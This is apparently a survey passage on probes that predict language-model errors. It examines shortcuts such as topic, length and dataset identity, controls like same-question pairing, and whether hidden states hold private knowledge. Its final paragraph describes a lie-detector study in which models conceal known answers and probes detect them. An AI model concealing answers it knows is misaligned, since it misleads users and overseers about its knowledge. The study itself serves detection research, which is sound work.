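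Someone who can grade a few hundred answers from the new task may get better results by training a new probe on them, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' difference-of-means probe needed fewer graded answers than that on TriviaQA.

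## Shortcuts that predict errors without reading the model's knowledge

Suppose a model gets 80% of science questions right but only 20% of history questions. A classifier that only recognizes history can give every history answer a low score and every science answer a high one. With equal numbers of both, its AUROC is 0.80, so it appears to detect when the model lacks knowledge. But if the model answers questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly, the classifier will still give those answers low scores. On a test with only history questions, it will do no better than chance.

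*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) uses the Lincoln case to explain how high scores on existing datasets can mislead. A hidden state encodes a question's topic as well as whatever the model has learned about it, and training a probe rewards any feature that predicts the labels.

### How the shortcuts arise

Question type can predict errors in much the same way as topic. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a guess at an open question is nearly always wrong. If a model gets 70% of the yes-or-no questions right and 30% of the open ones, a classifier that only tells the two types apart has an AUROC of 0.70 on an equal mix.

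An incomplete answer key can make a grader mark correct answers wrong, which gives a probe a shortcut. In ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A grader using this key marks "mathematics" wrong. The same problem affects questions about other people who worked in several fields, so a probe can learn to give low scores to all questions about someone's field of work.

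Some questions have the same label for every model, such as the unanswerable question "Do you like to go to the mountains?" in the SelfAware dataset. Seo and colleagues object that recognizing such a question takes reading comprehension rather than knowledge of mountains.

A classifier can also predict errors from dates in the questions. In Kazei's test, Qwen3 1.7B got 47% of the questions about earlier facts right, compared with 20% of those about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about recent events mention a year, so text features alone identified them with about 95% accuracy. If the earlier questions are all easy, a classifier can predict most errors by looking for "2025". Kazei therefore added obscure questions about older facts, and the model got only a third of these right.

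Those obscure questions also help test the effect of fame. Qwen got 62% of the well-known questions right, so a probe can score well by detecting how well known a person or event is. Fame is less clearly a shortcut than the others, because models learn more about people who appear often in their training data. But a probe can't use fame to tell which obscure facts a model knows. On the 153 obscure questions alone, Kazei's probe was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best text classifier.

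Length can predict errors too, as earlier sections showed. Harder programming tasks have longer descriptions, models often ramble when they don't know the answer, and a rule based only on length beat most probes at finding failed reasoning steps.

Combining several datasets adds another shortcut, the identity of the dataset. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicts which tasks AI systems will solve from the ability of each system and the difficulty of each task. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUROC of 0.806, even though this can't distinguish between two tasks in the same benchmark. Differences between the systems account for much of that score, since giving all tasks the same difficulty still produced 0.715. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling datasets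 can reverse the order of two methods, so that the one that ranks answers worse within each dataset scores higher overall.

### Subtracting what a small encoder can predict

Removing these shortcuts one by one is slow, and some will go unnoticed. Seo and colleagues instead estimate their total effect with a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

1. Put the questions to Llama 3 8B Instruct and label each answer right or wrong.
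2. Train a small neural network to predict these labels from Llama's hidden state just before it answers.
3. Train a second network of the same kind to predict the same labels from the vector that sBERT, a small sentence encoder, produces for the question.
4. Subtract the AUROC of the sBERT network, which is the AQE, from that of the hidden-state probe.

sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, about 0.3% as many as Llama. Seo and colleagues assume that it can recognize topics and question types but knows very few facts, so its score should show how much the question gives away. They credit the rest of the probe's score to the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

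The version of ParaRel they used has about 25,000 questions on 31 topics. They trained on 15 topics, then tested on other questions from those topics and on questions from the remaining 16. The table gives AUROCs as percentages. Confidence here is the average probability of the model's top candidates for the first token of its answer.

| Method | Same topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 88.76 | 70.34 |
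| sBERT (the AQE) | 82.61 | 57.55 |
| Probe minus sBERT | 6.15 | 12.79 |
| Confidence, normal prompt | 71.03 | 59.51 |
| Confidence, one-word answer | 69.23 | 73.12 |
| Probe plus one-word confidence | 88.95 | 76.09 |

On familiar topics, sBERT scored only 6.15 points below the probe, without any access to Llama. On new topics, both scores fell sharply, but sBERT's fell further, widening the gap to 12.79 points.

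The one-word confidence score varied much less. Seo and colleagues obtained it by telling the model to answer in one word. With a normal prompt, the first token often repeats a name from the question or begins a stock phrase, so its probability reveals little about the answer. When Llama was asked to explain *Breaking Dawn* under the one-word instruction, by contrast, its most likely first token was the start of "Twilight", the name of the series. This score was almost 20 points below the probe on familiar topics but nearly 3 points above it on new ones. Combining the two gave the best result on new topics. The score may have varied less because a single number carries little information about the topic.

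The results were different on Explain, a dataset that asks for a longer explanation of a person, place or work. Separating the topics reduced the difference between the probe and sBERT from 15.28 points to 6.66. For Llama 3 70B, the difference fell from 16.00 to 8.87. One-word confidence also did worse than the probe on Explain, even on new topics, scoring 62.28 against the probe's 68.55 for the 8B model.

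### How far to trust the subtraction

Seo and colleagues take the larger difference on new topics as a sign that the probe uses more of the model's knowledge when shortcuts are weak. The ParaRel numbers don't establish this, because AUROC points need not add up. Suppose a topic signal and a knowledge signal are independent, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. If a probe combines them in the best way, then

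z(combined) = √(z(topic)² + z(knowledge)²)

where z is the AUROC converted to a position on the standard bell curve, so that an AUROC of 50 becomes 0 and one of 84 becomes about 1. A knowledge signal that scores 70 alone would raise a topic score of 82.61 to 85.9, a gain of 3.3 points. The same signal would raise a topic score of 57.55 to 71.2, a gain of 13.6 points. The difference can therefore grow fourfold while the knowledge signal stays the same.

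Working backwards from the real scores with the formula gives an AUROC of about 78 on familiar topics and 69 on new ones for the part of the signal that sBERT missed. The subtraction suggests the opposite order. These figures are rough because they assume bell curves, but they show that the subtraction's results can't be compared across datasets.

The encoder adds errors in both directions. If sBERT has learned which names are famous, its score includes a little knowledge and the subtraction removes too much. If sBERT misses features of the question that Llama's hidden states encode, the subtraction removes too little. A stronger text model, such as the boosted trees that beat Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe on familiar kinds of trivia questions, can find more of these features. Another large language model would be an even stricter comparison.

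Even so, on the familiar topics in ParaRel, a probe with a score of 0.80 would do worse than sBERT, a tiny encoder that sees only the question. This doesn't depend on the subtraction or on whether sBERT knows any facts.

### Controls and what they rule out

Researchers use several controls against shortcuts, and each deals with only some of them.

| Control | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
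| Shuffled labels | chance patterns, such as a lucky choice of layer | every real shortcut |
| New topics in the test set | error rates learned for each topic | question type, fame, length |
| Removing length from hidden states | straight-line effects of length | other effects of length, all other shortcuts |
| Text-only baseline | whatever the baseline can learn from the text | cues that the baseline misses |
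| Pairs of answers to the same question | everything about the question | features of the answer, such as its length |

Kazei shuffled the labels because the comparison slightly favored the probe, which could use the best of 29 layers, while there were only four text baselines. The shuffled runs showed that a lead of about one percentage point is not evidence that the probe is better. But shuffling also breaks the link between topic and errors, so a probe that only recognizes history questions would easily pass this test. Shuffling labels only among questions on the same topic would be stricter, because the probe could still learn each topic's error rate from the shuffled labels.

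Di Cicco's straight-line method for removing the effect of prompt length reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842 in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, the earlier version of the study. If a number in the hidden state jumps once a prompt passes a certain length, a straight line removes only part of the jump. The method can also remove too much when hard tasks have long descriptions, because it takes out some of what the model has computed about difficulty.

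Comparing answers of similar length controls for length without fitting a straight line. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides responses into four length bands. Its detector's AUROC ranged from 0.955 to 0.980 across the bands, compared with 0.894 to 0.968 for an external judge. The longest band runs from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still help predict errors within it. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.865 in the longest tenth of responses, but that group contained only 31 responses.

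Text-only baselines usually do worse than probes, but there are exceptions. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that question length alone scored 0.73 for Qwen2.5 1.5B on mathematics when the model gave its single most likely answer, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. For a distilled DeepSeek model on code, word frequencies scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81. In contrast, Kazei found that hidden-state probes for Llama 3.2 3B far outperformed text baselines. When Kazei moved the Llama probes between three question sets without retraining, they kept about 81% of their lead over always guessing the more common label, so a shortcut specific to one dataset can't easily explain their performance. The leads for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B collapsed in the same test.

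Splitting a test by difficulty is a rougher control. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a probe had a higher AUROC than a model judge at all five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset, for all three models tested. Its lead, which ranged from 0.021 to 0.188, therefore didn't depend on mixing easy problems with hard ones. But the levels are the dataset's own ratings, and problems within a level can still differ in difficulty for a particular model.

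### Several attempts at the same question

Pairing right and wrong answers to the same question removes every question-side shortcut at once, including those nobody has noticed. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains why pooled scores can't do this:

pooled AUROC = λ × same-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × different-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. With one answer per question, λ is zero, so the pooled score does not directly test whether the estimator can distinguish good from bad answers to the same question. Sampling more answers per question barely raises λ if there are many questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which tests scores based on token probabilities, 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

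Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 published DeepSeek-R1 solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution's predicted score was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and 92% of problems had only one other attempt. This predictor uses the text of neither the problem nor the solution, but its AUROC was 0.873. It isn't a usable detector because it needs graded attempts at the same problem, but it shows that a probe could reach a typical published score on reasoning tasks just by measuring difficulty.

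Bulut then reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. The data covered 128 MATH problems, with 256 solutions each from a distilled 7B DeepSeek model. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with a good mix of right and wrong solutions, its same-question AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

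*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports much the same for agents that carry out tasks over many turns. The table compares the results.

| Source | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Same-question or same-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | hidden states after four tokens | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* | gap between top token scores | 0.799 | 0.583 |
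| *Disentangling Task Difficulty* | the agent's actions so far | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |
| *Disentangling Task Difficulty* | known difficulty of the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

A probe trained on pooled data might miss a weaker signal about the attempt itself. Bulut checked for this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training a new probe. Its same-question AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens and peaked at 0.556 after 32. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and three of these probes had early AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

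Bulut's result applies to the start of the reasoning, when the model may not have made its mistake yet. Probes that use a finished answer have more information, and some rank answers to the same question by correctness well above chance.

### When a probe follows the model's opinion

Even with same-question pairs, a probe trained on correctness may be detecting whether the model endorses an answer, because a model tends to endorse its right answers and reject its wrong ones. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated correctness from endorsement using cases where the model misjudged its own answer.

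Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then kept one right and one wrong answer to each question that had both. Lu asked the model in a separate prompt whether each answer was correct, and discarded pairs with an uncertain judgement. Lu then took the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers as a correctness direction. Each question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty couldn't affect this direction.

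Lu trained the direction on mathematics and tested it on questions about film actors, and vice versa. The tests used only right answers that the model had rejected and wrong answers that it had endorsed. A direction that tracks correctness should score the right answers higher. In all eight tests, the wrong answer scored higher in most pairs, from 57% to 87% of them.

Lu also estimated separate directions for endorsement and correctness. The endorsement direction predicted endorsement in the other domain with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44. The gap remained after Lu removed the effects of response length and token probability, and neither shuffled labels nor random directions reproduced it.

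These are unusual cases, chosen because the model's judgement was wrong. On ordinary answers, judgement and correctness mostly agree, so a probe that tracks the model's judgement can still be useful. It would fail on confident mistakes, which are the ones a user most needs to catch. Lu's test is also difficult for probes because it uses a simple difference of averages and applies it to a new domain. Tan and colleagues' accuracy probes, tested on the dataset they were trained on, did detect many of the errors that models make consistently.

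### Benchmarks that give the label away

Prewritten answers bring shortcuts of their own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 hallucination detectors on six datasets, using up to 12 models from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Four of the datasets supply both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector can learn how their wording differs. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the answers, a baseline that only compares the words of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. (It needs the reference answer, so it tests the benchmark and couldn't serve as a detector.)

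Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, uses changes in hidden states between four upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. This drop is consistent with Cho and colleagues' tests, which suggested poor transfer to and from HaluEval.

Supervised probes did better than most other methods on HaluBench, which the paper treats as a set of freely generated answers. DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. It is unclear how much of this performance could come from the text alone, because the paper gives the word-comparison baseline on HaluBench as about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. Both probes did no better than chance on RAGTruth, where people labelled answers that were based on retrieved documents.

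A month later, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reported AUROCs of at least 0.997 for simple probes on the question-answering part of HaluEval. Methods that sample several answers scored at most 0.55 on every dataset in the paper. We would expect this gap with prewritten answers, since a model's own samples provide little information about a sentence ChatGPT wrote. The probes resemble SAPLMA, which scored only 0.54 on HaluEval in *PARALLAX*, so the two papers must have set up the task differently. Training a text-only classifier on the same answers would show how much of the 0.997 requires hidden states.

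## Whether the estimators use knowledge that only the model has

A probe can beat every simple text baseline without using anything private to the model, because another language model reading the same question might predict the errors just as well. Suppose Llama answers that Hungerford is in Ireland. The claim that its hidden states reveal the mistake could mean that they predict it better than Qwen's hidden states do, that they mark "Ireland" as false rather than just as a guess, or that they favor "England" even though Llama wrote "Ireland". Each of these claims could be true without the others, so they need separate tests.

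### Models judging each other's answers

If a model had special access to its own reliability, it should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict both models' correctness on MMLU. When shown the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model (it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly, and Llama 78.3%), so it can recognize wrong answers more often. This may also explain Kapoor and colleagues' finding that Mistral was better than Llama 2 at judging Llama 2's answers.

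Xiao and colleagues then hid the answers, so that knowing more facts would help less. Each model had to predict from the question alone whether it or the other model would answer correctly, and neither was clearly better than the other model at predicting its own success. For example, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These two figures are weak evidence, since always predicting that Llama would be right would also be about 78% accurate.

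Their main experiment gives stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models, naming the answering model in the prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned separate copies, each on a single model's answers. The table gives AUROCs on MMLU.

| Model under judgement | Estimator trained on that model alone | Estimator trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
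| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3 8B (itself) | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3 Mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The general estimator showed no visible drop in performance on other models. Its score on Qwen3 8B, the model it was built from, lies between its scores on Gemma and Llama. It also did at least as well on two new models as estimators trained specifically for them. Some of its lead probably comes from having more training data, because Xiao and colleagues matched the total number of training examples, which gave the general estimator about eight times as many as each of the others.

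Much of what the estimator learned seems to be how to check an answer, regardless of which model wrote it. For a version that was given only the question and the letter of the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still above the 0.810 of an estimator trained on one model.

The general estimator transferred less well to a new dataset. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as an estimator trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration error was higher (0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the error to 0.031.

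An outside reader with enough knowledge and enough graded answers can therefore judge a model's answers as well as the model itself can, or better. The model could still have a little information that the outside reader lacks, but not enough to outweigh the reader's other advantages.

### Questions on which two models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for a private signal by training the same kind of probe on different models' hidden states. All their probes read the last token of the question, so none could check the answer. A self-probe used the states of the target model, whose success it had to predict. An external probe predicted the target's success from another model's states for the same question. They measured

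premium gap = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best external probe

This resembles Seo and colleagues' subtraction, with language models of similar size to the target in place of a small sentence encoder.

Across all the test questions, the gap was close to zero. Gemma 2 9B was the only target with a consistent advantage on factual questions, but its states were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success. This suggests that its states contain better information about the questions in general, rather than special information about its own reliability.

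Agreement between models can hide a private signal, though. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose Llama and Gemma each get half of the questions right and have the same result on 80% of them. A probe that predicted Gemma's success perfectly, but used no other information about Llama, would predict Llama's success with an AUROC of 0.80. A self-probe that predicted Llama's success equally well would show no advantage, even though it used different information.

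Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes trained on all questions but scored them only on test questions that either Llama, the target, or Gemma, the external model, got right, but not both. On those questions Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong, so a perfect detector of Gemma's success would score zero at predicting Llama's, down from 0.80 on all test questions. They didn't train on the disagreements alone, because a probe on Gemma could then have learned to predict Llama's success by reversing Gemma's signal.

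The table gives the premium gap at the best layer. Positive numbers favor the self-probe. Mintaka is another set of factual questions, and GSM1K contains problems like those in GSM8K.

| Dataset | Test questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | all | +0.011 | −0.011 | +0.009 |
| Mintaka | disagreements | +0.056 | +0.065 | +0.033 |
| TriviaQA | all | +0.031 | −0.007 | −0.005 |
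| TriviaQA | disagreements | +0.081 | +0.030 | +0.039 |
| HotpotQA | all | +0.024 | −0.012 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA | disagreements | +0.035 | +0.042 | +0.031 |
| MATH | all | −0.004 | −0.010 | +0.004 |
| MATH | disagreements | +0.005 | −0.007 | +0.011 |
| GSM1K | all | −0.028 | −0.009 | −0.029 |
| GSM1K | disagreements | −0.145 | −0.090 | −0.096 |

On disagreements about facts, the self-probe was ahead in all nine cases. The advantage was near zero in early layers and grew with depth, as we would expect if it came from the model retrieving a fact. The self-probe had no advantage in mathematics. The large negative figures for GSM1K come from only 142 to 216 questions per pair of models, so they are noisy.

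The self-probes' advantage on factual questions is real but small, between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC when averaged over layers. The paper's headline figure of about 5% is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC that the self-probe closed. The best-layer results imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions, little better than chance.

The choice of questions also makes the gap look more useful than it is. If Gemma's states contain information about Gemma's own success, that information misleads the external probe on these questions and lowers its performance. Part of the gap then comes from that drop, which still suggests that models hold information about themselves but doesn't make the self-probe any better at finding errors.

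Grading mistakes add noise as well. Ashuach and colleagues marked a factual answer correct if it contained an accepted answer word for word. If 5% of each model's labels were wrong at random, about two in five of the apparent disagreements would come from grading errors.

They also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns. On the factual datasets, probes on these lists kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' lead over chance. Much of the signal therefore seems to depend on how familiar the model is with the things in the question. A model can be very familiar with Barack Obama but still get his birthplace wrong.

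### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, used this kind of error to test whether hidden states reflect an answer's truth or only whether the model is recalling learned information. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama's name often appears near "Chicago". The answer is false, but it comes from a strong learned association. If the model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, the answer doesn't come from any learned association with her.

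They separated the two kinds of error as follows.

1. Turn 12,293 facts from Wikidata into prompts, and let the model complete each one.
2. Compare the completions with the known answers.
3. For each wrong answer, stop the model from attending to the subject's name, and measure how far its output probabilities shift, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
4. Call the error associated if the shift is larger than the average shift for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

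Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors on each kind of error, mixed with an equal number of correct answers. The first three detectors in the table are probes trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of the kind tested. The scores are AUROCs.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
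|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer's token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All five did well on unassociated errors and badly on associated ones. This is partly due to the labelling, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. A detector that measures this dependence can hardly rank such errors below the correct answers. The trained probes are a better test because they could have learned any other difference between associated errors and correct answers. Their best score was 0.69, so the hidden states may carry some information about truth, but much less than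 about recall. The last-token probe used the final layer, and a middle layer might have done better.

Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. For Llama, they made up 14% of all answers about the subjects with the most page views, while unassociated errors made up 34%. For the subjects with the fewest page views, the shares were 1% and 94%. A detector tested mostly on obscure people could therefore look excellent but miss many mistakes about the people users are likely to ask about.

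Training the model to refuse gave a similar result. After being trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it didn't distinguish between these two groups. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

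Orgad and colleagues found a related pattern by sampling 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. When asked to name the town in southeast Wales that became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral 7B Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. They called a question consistently incorrect if the same wrong answer appeared in at least half the samples, and put it in another group if the samples contained more than ten different answers.

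They then trained probes to recognize each group from the hidden states of a single greedy answer. Across four models, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions the model answered in many different ways, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those it consistently answered incorrectly. On trivia, hidden states are therefore a better guide to whether the model has settled on an answer than to whether that answer is wrong.

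The same probes were better at recognizing consistently incorrect answers on other tasks, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on a pronoun test and 0.69 to 0.91 on arithmetic. The pronoun test has few possible answers, so nearly every question is either consistently correct or consistently incorrect, and a probe that recognizes one group also recognizes the other. Tan and colleagues' accuracy probes detected many repeated trivia errors, but they had an easier task than Orgad and colleagues' probes, which also had to separate repeated errors from other kinds of error.

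### Choosing among thirty answers

A model might also hold the right answer internally while it writes a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues tested this by using their correctness probe to score all 30 sampled answers and choose the one with the highest score. The table compares the accuracy of the most common answer with the accuracy of the probe's choice.

| Model | TriviaQA | Arithmetic | Pronoun test |
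|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65% → 62% | 49% → 60% | 62% → 83% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 67% → 71% | 57% → 70% | 77% → 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% → 68% | 62% → 70% | 66% → 84% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71% → 73% | 91% → 91% | 76% → 83% |

The gains on trivia are small, and one is negative. They look more striking on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. On those TriviaQA questions, the probe for Mistral 7B Instruct picked the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random pick. For the World Heritage question, it picked the only "Blaenavon" among the model's answers.

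Orgad and colleagues selected such questions so that the most common answer would always be wrong. On questions the model mostly got right, the probe chose the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 99% for taking the most common answer. A user can't tell in advance which kind of question they have asked, so the overall figures are the fairer measure. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study the model rather than improve its answers, and conclude that a model can encode the correct answer but repeatedly generate a wrong one.

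### Probes against multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler comparison, since a probe and the model can both choose an option. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained linear probes to pick the right option using the hidden state just before the model answers. The table gives the model's accuracy and the probe's gain over it in percentage points.

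| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age stereotypes | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |

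On most knowledge tests, the probe found no information that was missing from the model's answers. On GSM8K, the output could reveal much more than the probe did, since Qwen got 91.6% right when it answered freely instead of picking an option immediately.

The large gains come from TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, where the probe may have learned the missing knowledge from its labels. Suppose a hidden state records which options are available but not which one is right. If "undetermined" is often the correct answer, a probe can learn from the labels to choose it more often, and so beat the model.

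"Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the BBQ questions. Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama's hidden states may indicate when a question lacks the necessary information, even if Llama answers it anyway. But the probes may just have learned how often "undetermined" is correct in the benchmark.

Park and colleagues also edited the hidden states to make the model's choice match the probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. The edit passes on whatever the probe learned from its labels, so the gain doesn't show whether the knowledge came from the model or from the labels. When Qwen wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA questions, the edit raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

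### A direction compared with a weak baseline

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains. A difference-of-means direction was computed from the right and wrong options for 50 labelled questions. Choosing the option furthest along this direction gave Qwen2.5 7B a score of 80.0% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 48% for the baseline.

That baseline ranked each option by the probability the model gave to its text, adjusted for length, and never showed the model a list of lettered options. Park and colleagues' results show that this matters a lot. When the models could choose among listed options on ARC-Challenge, the same Qwen model got 90.9% and Llama 3.1 8B got 85.0%, compared with 59.0% for the direction. Their questions had three options instead of four, but that can hardly explain the 26-point difference between Llama and the direction.

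On these science questions, the direction seems to do worse than the models' own lettered answers. The labels can only have helped the direction, so they can't explain why it did worse. The same reasoning applies to Park and colleagues' near-zero gains on knowledge benchmarks.

Armstrong and colleagues' gains on TruthfulQA may also come largely from the labels. A direction computed from science questions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points in three small models, while one computed from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised it by 38 to 45. TruthfulQA is full of popular misconceptions, so a direction computed from a few of its labelled examples could capture a preference for answers that sound cautious or debunk something.

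### Which results survive

The same objection applies to Orgad and colleagues' selection results. Their test questions were new, so the probe couldn't have memorized the answers, but it could have learned which kinds of answers tend to be right. Gekhman and colleagues' work on hidden factual knowledge compares answers to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation but doesn't rule out this kind of learning. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, cite a relative gap of 40% from that work between internal scores and scores based on the output. Unlike the token probabilities, the probe was trained on labels.

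Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote free-form answers, ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes in transfer tests. Rough automatic labels also created an apparent signal that persisted in these tests. They therefore built a task with exact labels and one-word answers, in which Qwen3 0.6B judged whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid.

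The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures absent from its training data. But most of this information was also in the output scores. Villuri and colleagues computed

margin = score for "YES" − score for "NO"

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero. If valid conclusions had margins around 6 and invalid ones around 4, the model would always answer "YES", although a cut-off of 5 would separate them. The real margins separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, so that knowledge can't have come from labels. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy to 81.0%. Showing the model four worked examples gave a similar accuracy of 81.9%.

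The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076 for the 0.6B model and by 0.008 for the 8B model. An observer who can see the output scores therefore gains very little from the hidden states on this task. The knowledge wasn't unique to Qwen either, since a probe on Phi-3.5 Mini scored 0.990 on the same trials.

The probe found more extra signal in a second task, where the model had to judge whether an ant would end up at a given position after a few moves on a grid. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so a probe that saw only the position scored 0.500. On short paths, the hidden-state probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59. This difference is harder to attribute to a rule learned from the labels, because the right verdict depends on combining the moves with the position. On longer paths, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.54, so there was little internal knowledge to find.

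In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) checked whether the training labels alone had taught the probe to recognize correct answers by testing it on facts the model didn't know. The probe had to identify the correct answer among four candidates. Across eight models, its balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 for known facts and 0.28 to 0.40 for unknown ones, with chance at 0.25. If the labels alone had been enough, the probe should have done much better on the unknown facts. Its score stayed high when a model concealed a known answer, and dropped to the unknown-fact level after Dingeto removed the knowledge by unlearning. This is good evidence that a probe can detect an answer a model withholds. It is weaker evidence that models hold answers they can't give, because a model that conceals an answer may well give it when asked in another way.
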